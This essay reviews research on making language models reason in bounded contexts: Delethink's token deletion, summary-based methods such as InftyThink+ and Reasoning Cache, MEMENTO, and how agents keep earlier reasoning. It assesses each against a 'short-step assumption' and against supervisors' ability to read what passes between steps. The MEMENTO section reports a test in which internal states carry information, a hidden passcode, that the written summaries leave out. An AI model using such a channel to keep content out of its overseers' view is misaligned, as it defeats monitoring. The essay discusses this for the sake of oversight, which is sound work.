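The Delethink procedure deletes most of a model's reasoning every few thousand tokens and lets the model continue from what is left. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to reduce the compute needed for long reasoning, but it also directly tests the carried-state version of the short-step assumption. If later steps need a large part of what came before, deleting most of it should greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

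### Five rounds of reasoning

In the main setup, a model reasons for 8,000 tokens. The program running it then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, which brings its context back to about 8,000, and the program cuts again. This continues until the model answers or has used five rounds.

| Round | Reasoning in the context at the start, apart from the first 100 tokens | New tokens | Total so far |
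| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | Tokens 4,001–8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | Tokens 8,001–12,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | Tokens 12,001–16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | Tokens 16,001–20,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |

With a context of C tokens, a carried state of m tokens and I rounds, the model can write up to

C + (I − 1)(C − m)

tokens, which here is 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000. By the last round, nearly 16,000 of them are gone. The program keeps the first 100 because they may contain a plan. Everything else survives at most one cut, so the model has to keep rewriting whatever it will need later.

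The cut also removes the internal results that the model's layers computed for the remaining tokens. The model reprocesses those 4,000 tokens without the deleted ones, so only text passes from one round to the next.

### Why the cost grows more slowly

A transformer compares each new token with every earlier token in its context. Writing N tokens in one context therefore takes about N²/2 comparisons. Under Delethink, a round never involves more than 8,000 tokens, including the 4,000 that the model rereads, so it takes about 8,000²/2, or 32 million, comparisons. Writing N tokens takes (N − 4,000)/4,000 rounds, and the total is

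32,000,000 × (N − 4,000)/4,000 = 8,000N − 32,000,000.

A 24,000-token trace takes 160 million comparisons under Delethink, instead of 288 million in a single context. A 96,000-token trace takes 736 million instead of about 4.6 billion. These figures leave out the question, which is usually short. Doubling the length of a long trace roughly doubles the number of comparisons under Delethink and quadruples it in a single context.

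The saving in total computation is smaller, because a model does a fixed amount of work for each token it processes, and Delethink processes most tokens twice. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary reasoning and Delethink need about the same computation at 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens, Delethink needs about a seventeenth as much. It also needs far less memory. With ordinary reasoning, the internal results for a single million-token trace would fill the memory of an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, even with a model this small. Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that training this model on traces averaging about 95,000 tokens would take 27 months on one H100 with ordinary reasoning and seven months with Delethink.

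Developers who want very long reasoning therefore have a financial reason to limit the context available to each stretch of it. In this case, there is less reason to worry that competition would push them away from short steps.

### The same training with and without the history

The main experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues gave both methods the same training, unlike the earlier comparisons with hand-built pipelines. They started with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. One copy reasoned in a single context of up to 24,000 tokens, and another used Delethink with the same limit. At each of 1,000 training steps, each copy answered 128 questions eight times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was right and within the limit, and 0 otherwise. Training used DeepSeek's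 scoring formula from R1-Zero, so a right answer made all the rounds that led to it more likely.

The Delethink model matched or slightly beat the ordinary one on three mathematics contests: the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. It also did at least as well on science questions and programming problems, although neither model's training in this experiment had included any. A third copy, which reasoned in the ordinary way but had to stop at 8,000 tokens, scored 5.5 percentage points lower than the Delethink model. This makes it unlikely that the Delethink model did well only by finishing most problems before the first cut.

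Aghajohari and colleagues also trained models with smaller contexts and the same limit of 24,000 tokens. With contexts of 4,000 tokens, of which 2,000 carried over, the model did nearly as well as with 8,000. With contexts of 2,000 tokens, its accuracy started much lower and stayed lower throughout training, though the model still improved on the original.

The two methods differed more when the models could reason for longer than they had in training. The ordinary model stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the Delethink model improved up to 128,000 and needed as many as 140,000 to solve some AIME problems. Part of this gain probably comes from how a model decides when to stop. When Aghajohari and colleagues applied Delethink to the ordinary model after training, its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose by nearly four points, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement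 learning. They suspect that a model with fewer than 8,000 tokens in its context behaves as though it has plenty of budget left. The effect disappeared with contexts of 16,000 tokens. So the gain is good evidence that a model can use many more rounds, but weaker evidence that it reasons better with less history.

They then trained the Delethink model for another 150 steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens. It got 49% on the 2024 AIME, with traces that averaged 36,000 tokens. Ordinary training at that length was too expensive for them, so they could not compare the two methods on the longest traces.

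### Large models without the training

The results for models not trained with Delethink are more important for the argument from long-reasoning models. A model trained to work with deletions might learn an unusual style of reasoning that suits them. But gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B had learned to reason with their whole history available, and could have learned to depend on all of it. The prompt also did not mention the deletions, which came after a fixed number of tokens, wherever the model was in its argument.

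With contexts of 16,000 tokens, half of which carried over to the next context, Qwen3 did as well as it did with its full history, and gpt-oss-120b did almost as well. With contexts of 8,000 tokens, both models kept much of their accuracy but did worse than with their full history, and they gained less from extra reasoning. The table counts a question as solved if the most common answer across many attempts was right.

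| Questions | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 AIME (30 problems) | One fewer solved with deletion | Same problems solved |
| 2025 AIME (30 problems) | One fewer solved with deletion | Same number solved, with one different problem each |
| PhD-level science (198 questions) | 161 with deletion, 159 without | 138 with deletion, 138 without |

Qwen3's totals were equal, but the two methods didn't solve all the same questions. The conference version of *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the science questions Qwen3 solved with at least one method, it solved 77% with both and about 11% with each method alone. Two runs of the same method would also disagree on some questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the deletions.

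The science questions are also a weaker test than the math problems. Models write much shorter traces for them, and a model that answers within its first 16,000 tokens keeps all of its reasoning. The AIME results are better evidence, but they come from only 60 problems.

How much text a model needs to carry forward depends on the model. Aghajohari and colleagues tested the smaller R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, keeping the context at 8,000 tokens and varying the carried state from 1,000 to 7,000. They adjusted the number of rounds to keep the total limit at about 44,000 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, so carrying 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, was enough. Qwen3 did better on mathematics and programming when it could carry more. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that Qwen3 was built for contexts of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the R1-Distill models.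 If models with longer contexts learn to rely on more of their history, results from small models will understate how much the newest ones need.

A model can also fail to finish because the state it carries forward is too small. With 2,000-token contexts, the untrained R1-Distill models almost never reached an answer before the limit.

One likely reason an arbitrary stretch of recent text works so well as a note is that reasoning traces repeat themselves a lot, as the one about the base-16 number did. Aghajohari and colleagues published excerpts from around two of the cuts in their trained model's reasoning, and these contain ordinary working with no summary. In one, the model writes that its work is "getting a bit tangled" and starts again from the equation in the question.

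Because the question always stays in context, a model can also redo a calculation it has lost. Good accuracy under Delethink therefore doesn't mean that the last few thousand tokens contained every useful earlier result. The model may have recomputed some of those results from the question, or started a new attempt that didn't need them. Whether it kept, recomputed or did without them, the model managed with the question and a limited amount of text, which supports the carried-state version.

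### A crossword as a stress test

Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task on which the method would fail. In a crossword, a word the model found early can supply a letter of a word it tries to find much later. If the model doesn't repeat the early word, the cut deletes it.

Aghajohari and colleagues tested this on puzzles from CrossWordBench. The figures below, from the conference version of their paper, show the share of words that Qwen3 got right with contexts of 16,000 tokens and no special training.

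| Grid | Full history | With deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7×7 | 32.7% | 32.2% |
| 14×14 | 24.2% | 19.7% |

Deletion made almost no difference on the small grids, but on the large ones the model found nearly a fifth fewer words. The loss was greater with contexts of 8,000 tokens. Deletion also hurt gpt-oss-120b's results on the large grids but had little effect on the small ones.

Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the grid and its entries can be too long for the carried text. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a 14×14 grid has at most 196 letters, which would take a few hundred tokens to write out, and Qwen3 carried 8,000. Possible answers to unsolved clues would take more space, but the words already found would fit easily. More likely, the model didn't copy those words forward, since nothing indicated that earlier text would be cut. If so, training could fix much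 of the problem, though nobody has yet tested a model trained with Delethink on these puzzles.

The crossword still shows a limit of keeping only the most recent tokens. In most competition mathematics, a model can replace a long calculation with one number, but in a crossword, every word it has found may matter again. The state it must keep therefore grows as it works, and if it loses part of that state, it can't easily tell what is missing.

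### Twenty pages and the question

The untrained results are strong evidence against the idea that reasoning models succeed at competition mathematics because their later steps draw on most of what came before. Under Delethink, a model may need tens of thousands of tokens to find the right approach, but it never has all of them in context when it chooses its next step. So finding a useful subquestion doesn't necessarily require a long context, even when it takes a lot of reasoning.

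None of this makes the steps self-contained in Ought's sense, because the question is in the context of every round. The method in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt and a window of the most recent tokens, and drops old tokens one by one instead of in large cuts. With Qwen3-1.7B, no extra training and a window of about 4,000 tokens, it matched the accuracy of ordinary reasoning and ran about three times as fast. When the prompt also slid out of the window, the model forgot which problem it was solving, and its accuracy soon stopped improving.

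This isn't quite the isolation that Ought wanted, because nobody gave the model a clear subquestion in place of the original question. But it means that a few thousand tokens of working don't define a task on their own. Someone would have to write that task, and Delethink doesn't test whether anyone could.

The steps aren't very short either. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that 8,000 tokens is about 20 textbook pages. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 24 minutes just to read them, longer than Ought's relay players had for a whole turn. The 4,000 tokens carried forward are also unedited working, with false starts and half-finished sentences, so a supervisor would find them harder to check than a short note with a plan and a few results.

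Aghajohari and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative, for why the method works. One is that language models do most of their early training on short texts, perhaps 8,000 tokens long, and so reason better in short contexts. The other is that human reasoning may be roughly Markovian, with people stating the results they need and carrying them forward, and that models learn this pattern from human writing.

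The second is plausible as a description of written reasoning but less convincing as a claim about how people think. An author who writes down only a lemma still remembers the failed attempts behind it, and that memory can affect what they try next.

### Tasks that need older text

Later studies have mostly confirmed that models can do mathematics with a short history, but have found tasks for which a few thousand recent tokens are too few. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the model needed a window of at least 16,384 tokens to match ordinary reasoning. The model would start writing a function, then think in the comments, sometimes for thousands of tokens. By the time it returned to the code, the beginning of the function might have left the window. The researchers expect that training would teach the model to write shorter comments.

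Some information from outside their window can remain available to the model, because the method keeps the internal results for recent tokens. They estimate that a model can in practice use text from about one and a half windows back. Delethink is the stricter test because its cuts remove this information.

*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) found more evidence that older text matters. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, the average accuracy of three models with about 30 billion parameters rose until traces reached about 15,000 tokens and then fell. Restating important earlier insights later in the trace raised the peak accuracy, and doing so several times raised it further. The models had their full history in context but apparently made poor use of the older parts. Because some of that older text was valuable, the result counts against keeping only recent text by default. It also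 supports using short notes, since copying a few insights forward helped more than leaving them where they were.

Removing old text selectively can help much larger models. *Free()* (2026) describes a method that periodically deletes redundant steps from a trace. The method improved accuracy by an average of 3.3% across six sets of problems, with models from 8 billion to 685 billion parameters. On difficult problems that needed more than 80,000 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-235B solved none with its full history and about half with the deletions. Unlike Delethink, this method chooses what to delete by content rather than age.

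Delethink has had mixed results as a baseline in other studies. Cao and Xie (2026) found in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* that Delethink beat uncut reasoning on mathematics but did slightly worse on Sokoban. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), an untrained version of Delethink scored lower at every token limit than a method that passes on written summaries, partly because Delethink stops once the model has given an answer.

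Keeping the latest tokens is a crude way to select context, because it preserves an idea the model has just abandoned but drops a result from 10,000 tokens ago unless the model has repeated it recently. *InftyThink+* (2026) notes that repeated cuts gradually lose information, and that a written summary can keep an important result however early the model found it.

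## Reasoning that continues from written summaries

Several methods use some version of the same loop, in which a model carries forward a written summary of its reasoning, whereas Delethink carries the latest tokens.

1. The model reads the question and any earlier summary, and reasons for a limited number of tokens.
2. The same model, or a second one, summarizes the work so far.
3. The program running the model deletes the reasoning and keeps the summary.
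4. The model begins another round, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer or runs out of tokens.

### Learning to pause and continue

InftyThink, from 2025, taught models this loop by imitation. Its successor, InftyThink+, starts with the same kind of training and then adds reinforcement learning. To create the examples for imitation, InftyThink+ cuts ordinary reasoning traces into segments of up to 6,000 tokens. Another model then summarizes each segment in at most 1,000 tokens, using only that segment and the previous summary. A model that imitates these examples learns when to summarize and what a summary looks like, but this imitation training doesn't depend on whether the model's own summaries lead to right answers.

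Reinforcement learning adds that connection. The model attempts each problem several times, with up to five rounds per attempt. If the final answer is right, every round that led to it earns the same reward, so a good first summary gets credit for an answer that came three rounds later. The researchers also tried multiplying the reward by

1 − ((n − 1)/5)²,

where n is the number of rounds. A right answer then earns 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five.

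They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in a single context, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Aghajohari and colleagues used for Delethink. The results below don't include the penalty for extra rounds.

| | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME | PhD-level science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One context, before reinforcement learning | 26.7% | 24.5% | 29.4% |
| One context, after | 38.8% | 31.0% | 29.8% |
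| Summaries, before reinforcement learning | 29.5% | 27.9% | 32.3% |
| Summaries, after | 50.9% | 35.8% | 37.5% |

The summarizing model wrote more tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME (about 23,000, compared with 18,000) but finished sooner because its context stayed short. The extra tokens don't explain its lead, because with the penalty for extra rounds it wrote 13,000 tokens and still got 44.0%. The advantage was much smaller for a 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 58.7% with summaries and 57.1% in one context across four problem sets.

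Letting the model determine when it pauses to summarize improves its accuracy only slightly. When the researchers forced the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarize every 5,000 tokens instead, its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 50.9% to 48.4%. In the Delethink results, cuts at arbitrary points also did little harm to performance in mathematics.

### A series of complete attempts

*Reasoning Cache*, from February 2026, uses longer rounds. Each round is a full attempt at the problem, up to 16,000 tokens long, and nearly all reach an answer. The model then writes a summary, usually one or two paragraphs long, and tries again.

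In one problem, the model must find a set of different square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. The summary of its first attempt lists 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784 as the only valid set found. The model begins its second attempt by checking whether those numbers use each digit once. It most often used summaries this way, to check earlier work, and next most often to try a different approach. It very rarely ignored the summary and started over.

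This is closer to revising a draft than to dividing up work, because in every round the model gets the whole question and tries to answer all of it. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the problem could be split into parts.

Without special training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, improved from 40% to 57% on the November 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament as its budget grew from one round to twelve. The researchers then trained it to reason from summaries, rewarding each attempt only for its own answer and limiting each to 16,000 tokens. The trained model reached 66% after twelve rounds and nearly 70% with about half a million tokens. A version that the model's developer had trained specifically for long reasoning scored 62.5% in a single context.

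The gain comes only partly from having more chances to be right. On a set of olympiad problems, 16 rounds linked by summaries did significantly better than a vote among 16 separate attempts, which use about the same number of tokens. The researchers also collected problems that the original model had failed in 256 independent attempts. In 16 runs of 16 rounds each, again 256 attempts in total, the original model solved 20% of these problems at least once, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Another 256 independent attempts would also have solved some of them, so the 20% may be partly luck. The trained model's lead is better evidence that training can improve a model's ability to reason from summaries.

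A short summary was also more useful than the full text of the previous attempt. After twelve rounds, the untrained model scored 50.0% on the tournament when it received the whole attempt and a request to refine it, and 56.7% when it worked from summaries.

However, the rounds can't be very short. Accuracy barely changed when they were cut from 16,000 tokens to 8,000, but it dropped substantially at 4,000. At that length, nearly half of the attempts broke off before reaching an answer, and their summaries recorded so little progress that the model tended to start over.

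### Sixty-four multiplications

In these experiments, a summary may help by passing on useful results or simply by replacing a long context with a short one, and we can't easily separate the two. Cao and Xie built a task in which earlier results are useless. The model receives a list of 64 unrelated multiplications, such as 667 × 34, and has to answer them in order. The only history it needs is its place in the list and any partly completed multiplication.

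They gave 24 such lists to the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model without further training. In one condition, the model kept its full history. In the others, the program cut the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and kept only the question and a carried state of at most 256 tokens.

| What the model kept besides the question | Multiplications right |
| --- | --- |
| Its full history | 46.9% |
| The first 100 and last 156 tokens, as in Delethink | 70.7% |
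| A summary by an untrained model and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A summary by a trained model and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A perfect progress note and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

A simple rule wrote the perfect note, which stated which problems were done, listed some recent answers and named the current problem.

With its full history, the model did well at first, but its accuracy fell steadily to below 5% on the last few multiplications. These were no harder than the first ones, and nothing the model had written could have misled it about their answers. Running out of tokens doesn't explain the decline either. In a separate test with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the model answered the last seven problems about half the time, and only 7% of those answers were right. Every method that deleted the history stayed above 60% accuracy throughout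 the list. For this model, then, a long context itself lowers accuracy, even when it adds only the model's own earlier work on unrelated problems.

Deleting the history caused a different failure when the summary didn't record which problems were done. In one run, the first cut came in the middle of Problem 13. The untrained summary contained only the unfinished multiplication, written as though it were a complete question. The model finished it, gave 22,678 as its final answer and stopped, leaving 51 problems undone, although the full list was still in its context. The trained summary also listed Problems 1 to 12 as done, and the model went on to get 63 of the 64 right. Across all runs, 90% of the trained summaries recorded which problems were done, compared with 52% of the untrained ones.

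The untrained summary had turned Problem 13 into a self-contained step of the sort Ought wanted. That would have worked in a pipeline, where a program would have collected the answer and sent the next question. But here the model also had to manage the list, so it needed a record of its place in the larger task.

Revising complete attempts worked badly on this task. Cao and Xie gave the Reasoning Cache method 128,000 tokens and a perfect list of the model's previous answers. After eight attempts, it got 28% of the last seven multiplications right, while trained summaries got 80% right with fewer than half as many tokens. Each new attempt tended to start again at Problem 1, so the model's context was as long as before by the time it neared the last problems. When the parts of a task are independent, working on a few new parts at a time does much better than repeatedly attempting the whole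 task.

### Larger models in long contexts

A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unusually bad at long contexts. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested much larger models by putting a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad problems.

| Model | Accuracy on the problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
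| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

All five models did worse and reasoned less. The researchers read traces from a smaller set of models and found no sign that the plays had confused them. At most, a model noted that the text was irrelevant and moved on. Reasoning was shorter mainly after a model had found a first answer. Qwen3-32B wrote 12% less than usual before that point and 36% less after it, when it would normally have been checking its work.

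To test whether the context itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from almost finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones. With the same traces, the model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when the context had no irrelevant text and in 46% when it had 16,000 tokens of it.

Putting two unrelated problems in one prompt lowered accuracy more than adding the plays did for most of the models. Gemini's average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0%, and Gemma's from 72.7% to 52.8%. This is fairly direct evidence for giving independent problems to separate calls, but it doesn't show whether a single hard problem has independent parts.

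Recent models also decline in long contexts, but they lose only a few points, whereas the small model collapsed. Unlike the plays, a model's own reasoning is partly relevant to the problem it is solving. We should therefore expect a strong model to gain less from deleting its history than the multiplication results suggest.

### What a summary has to contain

In most problems, unlike in a list of multiplications, some earlier results matter later. Cao and Xie ran the same comparison on competition mathematics and on Sokoban, Futoshiki and Zebra puzzles (working out from clues who lives in which house). The program cut the reasoning about every 4,000 tokens, keeping the last 128 tokens and a summary of up to 512 tokens for each stretch it had deleted. Each method had 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The first six rows are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the last is for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

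| | Full history | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries | Reasoning Cache | Delethink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME, 2024–2026 | 53.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| BeyondAIME | 31.8% | 35.2% | 36.6% | 36.8% | 34.9% |
| Harvard–MIT, February 2025 | 29.9% | 34.1% | 35.7% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| Zebra puzzles | 48.1% | 51.5% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Sokoban | 37.5% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 35.7% |
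| Futoshiki | 45.2% | 34.2% | 46.1% | 42.4% | 45.9% |
| All mathematics, smaller model | 16.1% | 17.8% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 17.3% |

In mathematics, even untrained summaries worked better than the full history. In Futoshiki, untrained summaries lowered the score by 11 points, and trained summaries only brought it back to about its original level, since their 0.9-point lead is within the margin of error.

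In one Sokoban run, for example, the untrained summary repeated the model's latest moves one by one until it hit the token limit, without stating where the goals were. After 16 such summaries, the model had used its whole budget and gave a wrong answer. The trained summary listed the coordinate system, the goals, the boxes, the plan and the player's current position, which let the model solve the puzzle after four summaries and 19,000 tokens. Delethink did worse than the full history on Sokoban for a similar reason. A model usually sets up its coordinates and locates the goals early on, and the most recent tokens often don't repeat them.

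A summary can also include claims that the original reasoning doesn't support. In one geometry problem, the model had found the centres of three circles and was working on the fourth when its reasoning was cut off. The summary written before training listed all four centres, but gave the fourth the same coordinates as the third. The model continued from there and got the wrong area. The summary written after training marked the fourth centre as unfinished, so the model completed it and got the right area. On mathematics problems, about 30% of the facts that Cao and Xie extracted from Qwen3-4B's summaries before training were absent from the original reasoning or contradicted it. Training reduced this to 7%.

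Ought's judges had a milder form of this difficulty with short quotations, which may leave out context but are at least accurate. A model that starts from a false summary would have to redo the work that the summary was meant to save in order to discover the error.

Summaries may not work for some tasks, however well a model writes them. *Reasoning Cache* suggests that search problems are the likely exception, because the solver has to keep track of every option it has tried. A model can often summarize a proof by its lemmas, but it can't reduce a list of failed combinations to a conclusion. The paper didn't test this, but Delethink's results on large crosswords are consistent with it.

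### Whether the words are enough

All the methods so far pass only text from one round to the next. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that carries forward more than the text.

A MEMENTO model writes a block of reasoning and then a summary of it. In the training data, the blocks average about 1,150 tokens and the summaries about 194. After the model writes the summary, the program deletes the block but keeps the internal results that the model's layers computed for the summary. Because the model computed these results while the block was still in its context, they can contain information about the deleted text that the summary's words leave out.

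To find out how much this matters, Kontonis and colleagues tested a trained 8-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, first as usual and then with one change. After the model wrote each summary, the program discarded all the internal results and recomputed them from the question and the summaries alone. This lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 50.8%.

They also hid a random five-digit passcode in a block of reasoning and trained a small network to recover the digits from the model's internal results for later summaries. The summaries' words had nothing to do with the passcode. From the summary of that block, the network got 60–70% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. From the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone, it got 27%, or 23% with a model of 32 billion parameters. From a summary written before the passcode appeared, it did no better than chance.

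The 15-point drop is better evidence that a model will come to rely on these internal results if it has them than that text alone is too little. The model had learned to work with them always available, and Kontonis and colleagues did not retrain it to work without them. The models in InftyThink+, *Reasoning Cache* and Cao and Xie's experiments all continued from words alone and still beat their own full-history results on most tasks. It is still unknown how much accuracy the internal results add compared with a model trained for text alone.

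The channel matters for supervision regardless. One attraction of the carried-state version of the short-step assumption was that a supervisor could read everything that passes from one stretch of reasoning to the next. With MEMENTO, the supervisor can read the summaries but not the internal results that come with them. The passcode test shows that these results can hold content a reader would never see, though it doesn't show that a model uses them for anything in particular. A text-only restart closes this channel, and may reduce accuracy only slightly if the model has been trained for it.

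MEMENTO models also did somewhat worse than models that kept their full history. Kontonis and colleagues trained control models on the same traces without summaries. On the 2026 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter MEMENTO model scored 72.6% and its control 74.1%, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% and its control 64.7%. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller MEMENTO model to 64.9%, but its control had no such training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, models with and without summaries could solve nearly the same problems, so deleting earlier reasoning seems mostly to have made the models less consistent on problems they could still solve.

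### Who learns to write the summary

A good summary has to suit its reader, and the evidence on how to train for this is mixed. InftyThink+ replaced its model's summaries with ones from another model. Before reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. The model had apparently learned to write summaries that worked well for itself. It had also learned to read them, since a version without this training made poorer use of the same summaries.

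*Reasoning Cache* reports the opposite result. Rewarding a summary according to how many of the following attempts were right left the model no better than before training, and adding this reward to the usual training made the results worse. The paper suggests that the signal was too noisy, because an excellent summary of a problem that the model can't solve still earns nothing. This can't fully explain the difference, since InftyThink+ also depends on final answers, but InftyThink+ rewards the entire chain of rounds together instead of judging a summary by the next attempt alone.

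Cao and Xie avoided final answers altogether. They took the first 4,096 tokens of a model's reasoning on a problem and sampled eight continuations. They then measured how well the model could predict each token y_i of a continuation from the summary instead of the full reasoning:

Δ_i = log P(y_i | question, summary, last 128 tokens, continuation so far) − log P(y_i | question, full reasoning, continuation so far).

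If the summary has lost something that the model was about to use, Δ_i is negative. The summarizing model's reward is a weighted average of these losses, with gains counted as zero. With equal weights, this reward would favour copying the end of the reasoning, because the next few sentences depend mostly on the last few. Cao and Xie therefore gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted poorly from the last 640 tokens alone. They also subtracted a penalty when a summary reached its length limit.

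Training the summarizer didn't change the reasoning model, and it needed neither correct answers nor a stronger model as a teacher. It took five to six hours on three H100 chips, with about 2,500 mathematics problems or a similar number of puzzles. Training a smaller summarizer only to be brief lowered accuracy on the AIME problems from 55.3% to 48.1%, while training it with the full reward raised accuracy to 59.3%.

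Even strong models don't write good working notes by default. Kontonis and colleagues used a GPT-5 model to write the summaries for MEMENTO's training data and another call to grade them. Only 28% of first drafts passed. In a problem about the chance that two basketball teams would be tied after six games, the first draft mentioned a method for calculating the probability but left out the formula. After feedback on what was missing, 92% of summaries passed.

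In all these methods, the writer of the summary has just read the reasoning, so deciding what to keep is much easier than it would be for someone dividing up a problem in advance. These results therefore provide little evidence about the discovery version of the short-step assumption. They are good evidence for the carried-state version, though models usually need training or detailed feedback to write the state well.

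### Good division, or escape from a long context

Cao and Xie's comparisons make it possible to estimate how much of the benefit comes from what the summaries contain. In the multiplication task, trained summaries scored 35 points higher than the full history, and keeping only the last 256 tokens scored 27 points higher. Across all the mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B got 40.4% with its full history, 44.6% with Delethink and 46.5% with trained summaries. Delethink doesn't select what to keep based on its content, yet it produced about two thirds of the gain in mathematics. In Sokoban, however, Delethink lowered performance, so the gain from trained summaries must have come from their content.

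The failures of the full-history runs also suggest that most of the benefit came from avoiding a long context. In mathematics, some of these runs ended up repeating the same text in a loop. In the puzzles, the model often wrote that it was giving up, and then usually began to repeat itself. With the 4-billion-parameter model, cutting the context almost eliminated the loops in mathematics, whatever the model carried forward.

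This would explain why MEMENTO's models lost a little accuracy while Cao and Xie's gained. MEMENTO started from models already trained for long reasoning, so they probably had less decline to avoid. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by contrast, almost never writes more than 16,000 tokens in one go, and *Reasoning Cache* suggests that its developer trained it only up to about that length.

With a larger token budget, the quality of the summaries mattered less in mathematics. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B did as well with untrained summaries as with trained ones, perhaps because it had enough tokens to redo whatever work a poor summary had lost. In Sokoban and Futoshiki, untrained summaries were still worse than the full history at that budget. Reasoning Cache led in mathematics at 128,000 tokens, with 52.2%, but only because it kept making new attempts after it had an answer. It would have scored 42.9% if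 it had stopped at its first finished attempt.

A gain that comes from escaping a long context reflects a limitation of current models rather than a property of the problems. If developers train models that reason as well after 100,000 tokens as after 4,000, that part of the advantage will disappear, and so will one reason to work in short stretches. The carried-state version of the assumption requires only that accuracy doesn't fall when a summary replaces the history. This holds up well for competition mathematics, and for puzzles if the summary describes the whole position. But the state isn't always very short. Cao and Xie kept a separate summary for each stretch, so the model could be carrying nearly 4,000 tokens of notes by the end of a 32,000-token run, about as much text as Delethink carries.

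## How working AI agents keep, shorten and divide their context

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reasons, calls a tool such as a web search or a set of software tests, and reads the result. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds, and the developer has to decide how much of the growing history to give the model in each one. Since 2025, several companies have published measurements of the effects of those decisions.

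### Keeping earlier reasoning between tool calls

OpenAI's older programming interface, Chat Completions, drops a model's reasoning after each call. Later calls still include the model's earlier messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the reasoning behind them. The newer Responses API keeps the reasoning. OpenAI encrypts it and hides it from customers because the company does not want users to see a chain of thought that it hasn't trained to follow its policies. Customers therefore lose one advantage of short written notes, which is being able to read everything that passes from one call to the next.

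bennetbo (2026), a programmer, quotes OpenAI documentation that puts the benefit of the newer interface at 3% on SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software, with the same prompt and setup. Playbooks' *openai-responses*, an unofficial guide, lists a 5% gain on TAUBench, a test of customer-service agents. Neither gives the scores behind the percentages. The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) did publish before-and-after scores for its M2 model.

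| Test | What the agent does | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² | Handles customer-service requests | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Answers general questions with tools | 75.7 | 67.9 |

The loss was smallest in programming, perhaps because the files an agent has edited already record much of its work. A web search leaves a list of pages, but no record of which answers the agent ruled out or why.

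The effect was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The benchmark's official program deleted the model's reasoning after every action and left it a list of past moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old history instead of dropping it, the model scored 38.3%, compared with an estimated 48% for the average human tester. It also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI credits both changes but gives no separate score for either.

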